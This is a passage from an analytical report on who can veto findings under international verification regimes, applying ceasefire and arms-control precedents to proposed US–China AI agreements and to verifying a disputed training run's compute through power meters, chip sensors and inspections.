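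Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also worried about leaks, because Washington was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Najafi argued that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. Both sides may be right, since inspectors could probably get into the sites safely, and a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to let anyone record what survived.

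The bombing probably did far more than the voting to end the inspections. Iran had put up with five critical Board resolutions between 2020 and 2024 without expelling the inspectors, and it suspended cooperation only after the strikes. The agency did lose an agreement on resuming inspections because of the November 2025 resolution, but Iran had not let anyone into the bombed sites under that agreement. If the Board had needed unanimity, Russia or China could have blocked all of these resolutions. Iran might then have kept talking to the agency longer, but other governments would have had no formal finding about the three undeclared sites, and Iran could still have shut the inspectors out.

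One of those gates belongs to an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first told the agency about in June 2025. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the strikes began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

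## Who could block a finding under proposed AI agreements

No international body inspects AI training runs, so there are no findings yet to block. The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Researchers have drafted far more ambitious agreements, and the most detailed one would let either country veto an inspection of its own suspected sites.

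### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), the United States and China had just held their first dialogue on AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a continuing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents (quoted in IANS, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced the same two results (*Urgent*, 2026).

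In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. But in September President Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. In the same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents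 are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These arrangements include none of the six steps from complaint to response. Each government decides what counts as a serious incident and whether to report it, so neither needs a veto. A government with a secret training run would not use the channel.

### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full treaty text with commentary. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote it in 2025. They think an AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, and they want governments to ban building one until researchers know how to control it, which may take decades. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also list steps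 governments could take now, including hotlines between American and Chinese officials, which the September channel resembles.

The draft treaty would create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body with a Director-General. Under Article III, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus", and a proposal without consensus fails. The draft does not define "proactive", but the word probably covers any decision to take action. Either member alone can also veto the technical body's decisions.

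Other countries could join the treaty but would have no seat on the Council unless it admitted them. The Council's two members could amend the treaty for everyone by agreeing between themselves. The two countries with the most advanced AI, also the most likely suspects in a serious case, would therefore hold the vetoes. In this respect the Council is more like the JMCs, where the warring parties held the veto, than the ICCS, which had four outside states as members.

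Scher and his colleagues argue that the Council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", since no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. They also want few members so that the Council can update the rules quickly, and they value consensus because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure. These are good reasons to give both countries a seat and a veto over amendments, but weaker reasons to require consensus on accusations, where a veto protects the accused rather than the limits.

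The effect of a disagreement depends on what the Council or the inspectors are deciding.

| Decision | Who can block it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The American or the Chinese inspector | The run does not start |
| Pausing a run already under way | Either Council member, by vetoing the technical body | The run continues |
| Keeping an emergency change to the limits beyond 30 days | Either Council member | The old limit returns |
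| Inspecting a suspected site | Either Council member | No inspection |
| Finding a violation | Either Council member | No finding |
| Attacking a suspected site | Nobody in advance | The Council reviews the attack afterwards |

A member could also deprive the technical body of money. The Council adopts the budget, which its own members pay for, and Article III contains no fallback if they disagree. The 1973 protocol provided that the ICCS would keep its old level of funding in that case.

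### Runs that need two signatures

The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Sixteen H100 chips take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a declared facility.

Before a run between the two limits, the developer would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes, and Article IV neither requires reasons nor provides an appeal.

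The veto here works against the developer. If an American company wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, the Chinese inspector could prevent it without proving that anyone had broken the treaty. In Vietnam, by contrast, a member who withheld agreement left the suspected party free to carry on.

An inspector could abuse this power to hold back a commercial rival. The other side could retaliate, though, because Chinese developers would need an American signature too. Each government would hold something the other wanted, as in the exchange of prisoners for withdrawals in 1973. Developers elsewhere would have no such protection, because an Indian company would need both signatures but India would have no say over runs in America or China. The Director-General could exempt safe uses such as medical technology, but either Council member could veto the exemption.

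Once a run has begun, the veto can favour the developer. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause, but Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for pauses. Read literally, it would allow the United States to overrule a pause at an American data centre. Scher and his colleagues may not have intended this, and a sentence exempting pauses would fix it.

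A veto over changes to the limits could matter even more over time. The draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued and a member blocked any lowering of the 10^24 limit for two years, a permitted training run could achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, which should slow this progress if the ban worked. In an emergency the Director-General could lower the limit alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both members approved it. Russia was similarly able to close the UN panel on North Korea by refusing to renew its mandate.

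### Inspecting a suspected site

A country carrying out a secret run would not ask for permission. Suppose American satellites detect unexplained heat from a warehouse in western China, and Washington requests a challenge inspection under Article X. The Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China, which makes up half of the Council, could block it.

If China did agree, it would have to open the warehouse within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve the inspectors, which would give China a second opportunity to stall. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, so choosing them need not take long if both governments had already agreed on enough names.

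Scher and his colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. But the MIRI draft allows an inspection only if every Council member agrees, including the accused if it is a member. They also write that their Council "emulates" the IAEA's Board of Governors, yet a majority of that Board can make a finding over any member's objection.

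The Convention's rule excludes both the country that requests an inspection and the one that would receive it. On a council of two, that would leave nobody to vote if Washington accused Beijing. Since an inspection goes ahead unless enough members object, it would always go ahead. Each country would in effect have a right to inspect the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty.

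Governments worry that a rival would use a right to demand inspections to harass them or to spy. Article X partly addresses this by limiting challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, the number the INF Treaty initially allowed, and by requiring inspectors to pass on only what bears on the agreement. With these limits, a veto adds little protection against nuisance requests. It would still reassure a government that had an unrelated military secret at the site, but it would be just as useful to a government hiding chips there.

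The commentary calls challenge inspections "a critical function" because, without a credible threat of detection, each side would fear that the other was cheating. It does not explain why a suspected Council member should be able to block one. A country outside the Council could not block an inspection, although it could still object to the inspectors.

The two leading countries would also have sources of information outside the Council. Each could use its national technical means, and the other would be barred from interfering with them or hiding its activities from them. Each would run its own verification programme, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned. Informants could report to any party, and the parties would offer them asylum. The Council's veto would therefore matter most at undeclared sites too small or too well disguised for satellites to identify,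 where a cheating government would also put a forbidden run.

### Findings and attacks

Under Article XI, any country could raise a concern about another. The suspected country would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the Council could ask the technical body to collect documents and then decide whether there had been a violation. It could respond by demanding more monitoring, requiring the country to give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending the use of force.

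Article XI has no voting rule of its own, so the consensus rule in Article III presumably applies. The Council could then make a finding against Brazil or France, but not against the United States or China without that country's consent. Unlike the ICCS protocol, Article XI does not provide for separate views.

A clause in Article II would make a finding easier to reach. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it was trying to build superintelligence. The accuser would have to prove how the developer used the chips, but not what it intended.

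Any party could respond without a finding. Article XII allows a country with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the action meets the requirements.

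The Council reviews each attack afterwards, but the attacker may have a seat on it. If the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre because of mistaken intelligence, the Council could not conclude that the strike was unjustified unless the American member agreed.

Scher and his colleagues argue that countries will defend themselves against a mortal threat regardless of any treaty, and that stating the consequences openly improves deterrence. They also hope the deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before acting. If a country really were days away from building something that could kill everyone, it would be absurd to wait for its consent.

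But the draft oddly lets China veto an inspection of the warehouse but not an American strike on it. If a request for an inspection failed, an American president would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking based on satellite images, when a visit might have shown that the heat came from a cryptocurrency mine. Baker and colleagues would instead restrain enforcement, which is the more dangerous step.

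### Who has done the inspecting in the past

The MIRI draft would use both officials from the two rivals and an international staff. *Who Watches?*, which Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues produced at a two-day event in April 2026, counts how often past treaties used each. It draws on a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University and covers 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Of the 61 arrangements in bilateral agreements, 58 (95 per cent) were party-on-party inspections, in which each side sends its own officials.

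Two governments that want to check on each other have little need for a third, which helps explain the bilateral figure. The multilateral figure is more informative. Parties inspected each other in 53 per cent of the 38 multilateral arrangements, so even there international inspectors were used in slightly less than half. Bodies created by the treaty carried out inspections in 26 per cent, and existing outside bodies did so in the other 21 per cent.

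International bodies were responsible for nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, although they handled only about a fifth of all arrangements. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credibility matters more when countries distrust each other. But it may only mean that the drafters of large multilateral treaties like to include challenge inspections, whether or not anyone uses them.

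The data have other limits. One treaty can contribute several arrangements, so the 61 bilateral ones came from far fewer separate negotiations, many of them between Washington and Moscow. The database also records what treaties provide for, not whether inspectors found violations. Above all, knowing who inspects is not enough to determine who can block a finding. The Four-Party JMC and New START both used party-on-party teams, but an American complaint in the JMC could not proceed without Hanoi's agreement, while under New START the United States could judge for itself whether Russia was complying.

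In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used the same database to score each agreement's verification from 0 to 100. The scores combine six features, such as how deep inspectors can go and whether inspections happen automatically. The 1991 START treaty scored highest (58.69), followed by New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed verification system, scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues conclude that multilateral agreements produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons, and that the strongest systems came from "political symmetry" between the two sides.

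The scores are less precise than their decimal places imply, because the researchers chose how much weight to give each feature. Their explanation also fits poorly with the fourth-ranked agreement, the 2015 Iran deal, which was multilateral and required only Iran to admit inspectors. The scores measure only written rules, so New START ranks second even though its inspections collapsed. Still, the result suggests that the United States and China might accept intrusive inspections if each got the same access to the other.

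### Inspectors who do not wait for a vote

An "IAEA for AI" that copied the IAEA's voting rule would let a majority of its board make a finding against any member. The majority could outvote Washington or Beijing, although either could still veto binding sanctions in the Security Council. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new organisation with its own inspectors, modelled mainly on the OPCW, rather than giving the work to the IAEA itself.

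This organisation would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with measurements that companies volunteered. An anomaly in the data could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without an accusation from another government or approval by a council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an automatic trigger is necessary because governments have been unwilling to demand such inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. Such alliances probably explain part of the reluctance, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention governments have not demanded inspections of countries without powerful allies either.

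Automatic triggers would remove the veto from the decision to open an investigation, but the main political dispute would then be how to define an anomaly. If a 5-megawatt jump in power use counted, inspectors would spend their time visiting aluminium smelters, and if only a 50-megawatt jump counted, they would miss a cluster of 10,000 chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the threshold open and do not specify who would vote on it or by what majority. They also expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months, so a trigger that nobody could update would soon miss the runs that mattered, and a country that could block updates might not need to block inspections.

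Staffing is another weakness. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, by their figures, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An agency that could not pay competitive salaries would probably have to borrow experts from governments or companies. Those experts would come mostly from the United States and China and might be as reluctant to accuse their own side as the Polish officers in Vietnam were to accuse Hanoi.

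Some proposals fall in between. Chennery and colleagues would first have governments oversee AI laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later. A government can inspect its own companies without a foreign vote, but its rivals have little reason to believe the results. Scher separately suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The host would use its veto once, when choosing the judge, before it knew which building anyone would want to search.

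### Is a veto the price of joining?

Defenders of a veto usually argue that powerful countries will not join without one. Scher and his colleagues expect such countries to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. The United States and China can each make any AI treaty pointless by staying out, and nothing in the recent talks suggests that either would let others outvote it. Bessent warned before the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and Trump has been reluctant to accept any new limits. The agreements that scored highest for verification were mostly ones in which nobody could outvote Washington or Moscow.

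A government could give up its veto over findings and keep one over penalties. The United States, Russia and China have all taken part in the IAEA on those terms. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only for countries without nuclear weapons, so the three mostly accepted majority votes about other countries' conduct.

The Chemical Weapons Convention supports the reply better. All three joined it, and so gave up any vote on challenge inspections of their own territory. They evidently did not consider a veto over inspections essential in every field. But no one has ever demanded such an inspection, so they may have signed because they expected never to face one. Chemical weapons were also less valuable to them than advanced AI is likely to be.

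A government has less reason to block a finding against it if the finding leads only to a debate about sanctions that it can block. Israel and Lebanon accepted findings against their own side partly because the consequences were mild. A government has a much stronger reason to block a finding that may lead to a military attack, and Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, the day after the IAEA's vote, will have added to that concern. The MIRI draft makes it harder to separate findings from their consequences, because Article XII allows an attack based on "credible evidence", and few documents would look more credible than a finding by an international body.

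Drafters who wanted to separate the two vetoes would therefore have to limit the penalties as well, for example by requiring the Council to approve any attack in advance. Scher and his colleagues would object that this protects the suspected country when the danger is greatest. A compromise might let each side inspect the other without a vote, within the quota of 20 inspections a year, and require the Council's approval for force unless the suspected country had refused an inspection. A country that refused inspectors would then risk being attacked without the Council's approval, whereas under the present draft a Council member can refuse them without consequence.

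Washington and Beijing could also do without joint findings, as Washington and Moscow did. The technical body would already give both governments all its evidence, so a blocked finding would hide little from either. Other countries would lose more, because the draft does not oblige the technical body to send them the same evidence. They would have to decide which government to believe, as the NATO allies did for nearly five years over the Russian missile. A duty to send every inspection report to all the parties, which the Chemical Weapons Convention imposes on its Director-General, would solve much of this problem without taking away anyone's vote on penalties. But the two governments would have to let other countries read about their data centres, and they have not yet agreed to tell even each other what they are training.

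## One disputed training run under six decision rules

Suppose Arden and Brell, the invented countries from the river ceasefire, have signed an AI agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Brell declares that one of its companies trained a model on 10,000 H100 chips for two days. Inspectors suspect the training lasted ten days.

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations (989 teraFLOP) a second. Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data, so we assume they average 40 per cent of that peak.

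| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the cluster | 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 | 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP a second |
| Two days, as declared | 3.96 × 10^18 × 172,800 seconds | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Ten days, as suspected | 3.96 × 10^18 × 864,000 seconds | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

The declared run would use about two-thirds of the allowance, and the suspected run more than three times the allowance. The cluster would exceed the allowance after about 70 hours, so the inspectors would only have to prove that the run lasted one day longer than declared, not that it lasted all ten days.

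The result also depends on how close the chips came to their peak speed. Brell would have broken the limit within the two days it declared if they ran at 60 per cent of peak, but could have trained legally for ten days at 11 per cent. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The MIRI draft uses whichever way of counting gives the higher total, so two days of 8-bit training would come to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It also sets a stricter limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the agreement. If Brell's company had started from an old model, even the declared run would have been illegal.

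### Evidence about the other eight days

Brell says the company stopped training after two days and then used the chips for inference, which means answering customers' questions. The inspectors therefore have to find out whether the chips spent the next eight days on training or inference.

The building's power supply might show the difference. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether this rhythm could be detected with a meter outside the operator's control. In simulated data, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

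They also tried eight ways of disguising a run, but only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small experiments, disguised training also took 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If that held for a large run, ten days of disguised training would achieve as much as 2.7 to 5.2 days of ordinary training. At the lower end, Brell would have achieved more by training openly up to the limit.

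These results come from a model of a data centre, not a real one. The meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it.

Power is a poorer guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. From measurements on an older chip, the A100, they conclude that a power record alone sets only a loose limit on how much work could be hidden. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work under the same conditions. A meter might therefore show that Brell trained for longer than two days without establishing how many FLOP it used.

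A sensor on each chip could reveal more. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a probe clamped to one chip's power supply took readings during permitted work, and a monitor then flagged readings that differed. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of testing, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, probes on all of Brell's chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a rate based on one alarm is very rough.

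The monitor's main weakness is the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting training that shared the chip with permitted work and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the original recording closely.

Chip logs could give the total directly, but the suspect runs the chips. According to Kimpson and colleagues, there is not yet a tamper-resistant way to read the logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an extra processor in a sealed enclosure that could count operations and show that certain operations did not take place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later the MIRI draft estimated that chip mechanisms able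 to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, and it noted no significant recent progress.

Network taps would record the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would capture this traffic for both sides to check later, but the design does not address undeclared chips. A simpler option is to slow the connections. Training currently needs much faster links than inference does, so the MIRI draft would let its technical body restrict the links. If inspectors had installed slow links after the second day, Brell could hardly have continued training, and the parties would have little to dispute.

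Inspectors could also rerun part of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer divides a run into segments and saves the model at the start and end of each. The developer then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of these records, which commits it to them without revealing them. After the fingerprint is published, a random draw determines which segments the inspectors will recompute. If a tenth of the segments were false, thirty random checks would miss all of them about 4 per cent of the time.

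This would check whether Brell did the work it declared, but not what the chips did afterwards. Ten thousand chips provide 80,000 chip-days over the eight disputed days, and about 9,300 of these, added to the declared run, would break the limit. Brell would therefore have to account for about 88 per cent of the disputed time to clear itself.

People may be the best source of evidence for now. The suspected run would be about as large as DeepSeek-V3's, and the MIRI draft notes that the paper on that model lists 199 authors. Brell might need fewer people, but dozens would probably know how long the chips had trained. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. In 2025 they expected that states could evade the chip and sensor methods until researchers made substantial progress. Experiments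 in 2026 made real progress on sensors, but nobody has yet tested the sensors on a cluster like Brell's.

### Evidence that does not wait for a report

Instruments could make it harder for a blocking member to keep other governments in the dark, by sending evidence to every party at once.

| Evidence | Readiness | Could it go to every party at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter for the building | Tested in simulation | Yes |
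| Current probe on each chip | Tested on one chip | Alarms yes, detailed readings perhaps not |
| Chip logs | No tamper-resistant version | Totals only |
| Network taps | Schematic design | No, the traffic contains trade secrets |
| Rerunning segments | Published methods, but no computer that both sides trust | The result of each check |
| Whistleblowers | Usable now | Yes, but only as an allegation |

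Most of the restrictions exist to protect confidential information. Kimpson and colleagues note that researchers have recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. Even physical readings can therefore reveal secrets if they are detailed enough. A meter on the building's main cable is less intrusive because it measures only the combined power use of thousands of chips.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that chips report their computation directly to an international agency as well as to their original custodian. This would prevent Brell from withholding the figures, but the agency could still withhold them if its members disagreed. Sending the meter's readings to every government automatically would be safer. The agreement would then have settled the questions of opening a case and getting access before any dispute arose.

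### The same complaint under each rule

The table assumes that Arden complains as soon as it hears about the longer run, before any automatic evidence exists. It also assumes that Brell has two friends on the ICCS and one on the ICSC. In the MIRI draft, Arden and Brell take the two Council seats intended for the United States and China.

| Decision rule | Who can block, and at which step | What other governments still learn |
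|---|---|---|
| JMCs: the parties themselves, all agreeing | Brell, from the opening of the case onwards | Arden's accusation |
| ICCS: four outside states, all agreeing | Either of Brell's friends, from the opening onwards; Brell can refuse access | The members' separate views |
| ICSC: three outside states, usually two votes | Brell can refuse access; any two members can block an ordinary finding | A majority report and a minority report |
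| Bilateral arms treaty: each side judges | Brell can refuse access, but nobody can block Arden's accusation | Two opposing statements |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 31 of 41 Council members can stop it at the opening; 14 can prevent a finding by withholding their votes | The inspectors' report |
| MIRI draft | Brell, at a challenge inspection and at the finding | Arden learns nearly everything, while others may learn little |

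The JMC rule protects Brell best. Brell can call the complaint too vague and prevent a joint team from setting out. Arden's best hope would be to withhold something Brell wants, as the United States did when it halted its withdrawal. For example, if Brell relied on Arden for replacement chips, Arden could stop deliveries without asking the commission.

Under the ICCS rule, one of Brell's friends could say that there was "no adequate evidence" for an investigation, as two delegates did in 1973. That claim would sound weak if a power meter had already flagged eight days of apparent training. The friend could then accept the readings but deny that they proved anything, since Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other work can produce the same rhythm. A member determined to block a finding can quote the limitations that careful researchers publish about their own methods.

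The ICSC rule would leave the decision to the neutral member. Few countries could evaluate a disputed power trace on their own, so the neutral member might have to borrow specialists from Arden or Brell. The drafters would also have to decide whether breaking a FLOP limit was an ordinary violation, which two members could establish, or a grave one, which would require all three. If they classed it as grave because they feared large training runs, a finding would be harder to reach. Even then, the member friendly to Brell could not stop the other two from reporting what they believed.

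Under the arms treaty, Arden could accuse Brell without anyone's permission, but it would need evidence. Its satellites could detect the building and its heat, but training and inference both produce heat. Arden would need a treaty right to put its own meter on Brell's power cable. With the readings, it could judge for itself and choose a response.

The chemical weapons rule would give other governments the most information, because the Director-General must send the inspectors' report to all of them. But its timetable would be too slow for a training run. Brell could wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors landed before letting them into the site, and in that time its cluster could perform another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to complete a second illegal run.

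Under the MIRI draft, Arden's inspectors would already be at the site, and its government would receive all the monitoring data. Arden would probably know about the violation by the third or fourth day, even though Brell could veto the finding.

Article VII of the MIRI draft also requires the operator to switch chips off, and inspectors to check that they stay off, if the technical body cannot be sufficiently sure that the chips are complying. This default is useful because Brell would then lose by withholding evidence. But Brell could apparently veto a shutdown, just as it could veto a pause.

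### What voting rules do to true and false charges

A simple model illustrates what changing the decision rule can achieve. Four members consider a charge against Brell. Each member endorses the charge with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes the members decide independently.

Under unanimity, the chance of a true finding is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. If three votes are enough, the commission also reaches a true finding when exactly one member dissents, which adds 4 × 0.9^3 × 0.1 and brings the chance to about 95 per cent. A "certain blocker" is a member who votes against every finding, whatever the evidence.

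| Chance of a finding | Four of four | Three of four | Two of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| True charge, no certain blocker | 66% | 95% | More than 99% |
| True charge, one certain blocker | 0 | 73% | 97% |
| True charge, two certain blockers | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| False charge, no certain blocker | 0.8% | 8% | 35% |

A three-vote rule therefore helps greatly against one stubborn member but not against two, and it produces about ten times as many false findings as unanimity. The two-vote rule can overcome two stubborn members, but it upholds about a third of the false charges.

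The independence assumption fails for allies. Suppose each side's two members always vote together, and each pair endorses a true charge with probability 0.9. A finding then needs both pairs under either unanimity or the three-vote rule, so under both rules a true charge succeeds 81 per cent of the time and a false one 9 per cent. The three-vote rule would have no advantage over unanimity, which is why it would have done so little for the ICCS.

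Allies of the accuser cause a similar problem. If two members endorse every charge Arden makes, a false charge needs only one more vote under the three-vote rule. It then succeeds 51 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent under unanimity. A government that worries about false accusations therefore has a better case for a veto if it expects its rival's allies to sit on the commission.

Members' judgements can also be linked without any alliance. If all four rely on the same sensor and someone has corrupted its reference recording, they may all make the same mistake. Better technology would raise the chance that honest members endorse a true charge. If each of the four independently did so with probability 0.99, they would reach unanimity 96 per cent of the time. But a member who was certain to block would reduce that to zero, however good the sensor was.

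The model also shows that the absence of a finding can be weak evidence, or none, that a charge was false. Suppose that half of all charges are true. If a commission requires unanimity, has no member who is certain to block, and makes no finding, the chance that the charge was true is still about one in four. Under the three-vote rule, it falls to about one in twenty. If one member blocks everything under unanimity, the chance stays at one in two. The small number of findings in Vietnam was therefore very weak evidence that anyone was complying.

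### How a data centre differs from a battlefield

Brell's case is easier to investigate than most ceasefire violations. The ICCS had to watch a whole country at war, but here the inspectors have to watch only one building and a known number of chips. They could also install instruments before any run began, whereas the Vietnam teams usually arrived after the shooting.

This advantage shrinks if Brell uses smaller sites. According to the MIRI draft, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and those of 10,000 are probably also fairly easy, but it is uncertain whether this holds for 1,000, and clusters below 100 are likely to be difficult. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Brell could thus split its cluster evenly between two buildings or spread it over ten. Inspectors would then have to search for undeclared sites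 as well as watch the declared ones, and a veto over visits to suspected sites would matter more.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle than it was in Vietnam. A Polish officer could look at a crater without learning how to build a better gun, but an inspector who reruns Brell's training needs code that would be valuable to a competitor. The MIRI draft would require supervised access and forbid inspectors to remove storage devices, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas. Brell would therefore have a respectable reason to refuse some requests, whether or not it had cheated.

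Delay also helps Brell, whose cluster could reach the limit in three days. The helicopter investigation took about five days to reach the wrecks and return. Even the MIRI draft's short deadlines for explaining a concern and admitting inspectors add up to six days, enough time for the cluster to perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit.

A late finding is also harder to act on. The Soviet Union could dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar in view of American satellites, but Brell could delete its model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep a model's parameters from leaving the data centre, but that security would have to be in place before the run ended. A penalty might deter the next violation, but it could not reliably remove the model Brell had already trained.

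These differences favour a default that pauses a suspicious run while the members argue. But Arden could abuse a pause that required only a complaint. If Arden used all 20 inspections the MIRI draft allows each year, and each stopped the cluster for six days, Brell would lose 120 days of computing. A fairer rule would pause a run only when an instrument raised an alarm or Brell refused access. The pause should also end after a fixed time unless the inspectors found a reason to extend it.

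### Why the limit itself may be disputed

Brell's friends could accept that the run lasted ten days and argue that exceeding the limit did not matter. AI companies have given them material for this argument.

The best example is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explains how better algorithms and reinforcement learning increase what models can do. Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, said many recent gains came from algorithms and that the size of a run was a less accurate guide to progress than outsiders expected. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports his warning that a 10^26 FLOP threshold could miss some capable models.

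The disclosure did not cover every model, and the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But if good algorithms can replace much of the computation, Brell's friends can say that FLOP are a poor measure of danger. The MIRI draft estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, which supports them. At that rate, in about thirteen months a legal run at the limit could produce a model as capable as the one from Brell's suspected run, which Arden wants to condemn now.

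Arden can use the same estimate to argue that the limit is too generous and that even the declared run was dangerous. Anthropic's position is closer to Arden's here. McCandlish said that since June the company had recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers to 10^25, although it expected this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Better algorithms are a reason to revise a limit, perhaps downward, but they do not show that Brell complied with the limit it accepted.

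The argument about algorithms would still give a member friendly to Brell a respectable excuse. That member could accept every power reading and still refuse to call the run a violation, on the grounds that the rule no longer served its purpose. More evidence would not help, as in the Israel–Lebanon group's dispute over soldiers on leave.

Anthropic's disclosure also gives Brell a better defence. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude. If observers could misjudge some of the world's best-known models, Arden could also overestimate the computation used for a run in Brell by judging from the finished model's abilities. An unexpectedly capable model might result from eight extra days of training or from a better algorithm, and Arden would need evidence about the chips to tell which.

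Replacing FLOP with another measure would not end such disputes. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, but he also sees drawbacks in basing limits on it. Testing what a model can do would be closer to the real concern, but the MIRI draft uses a FLOP limit because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

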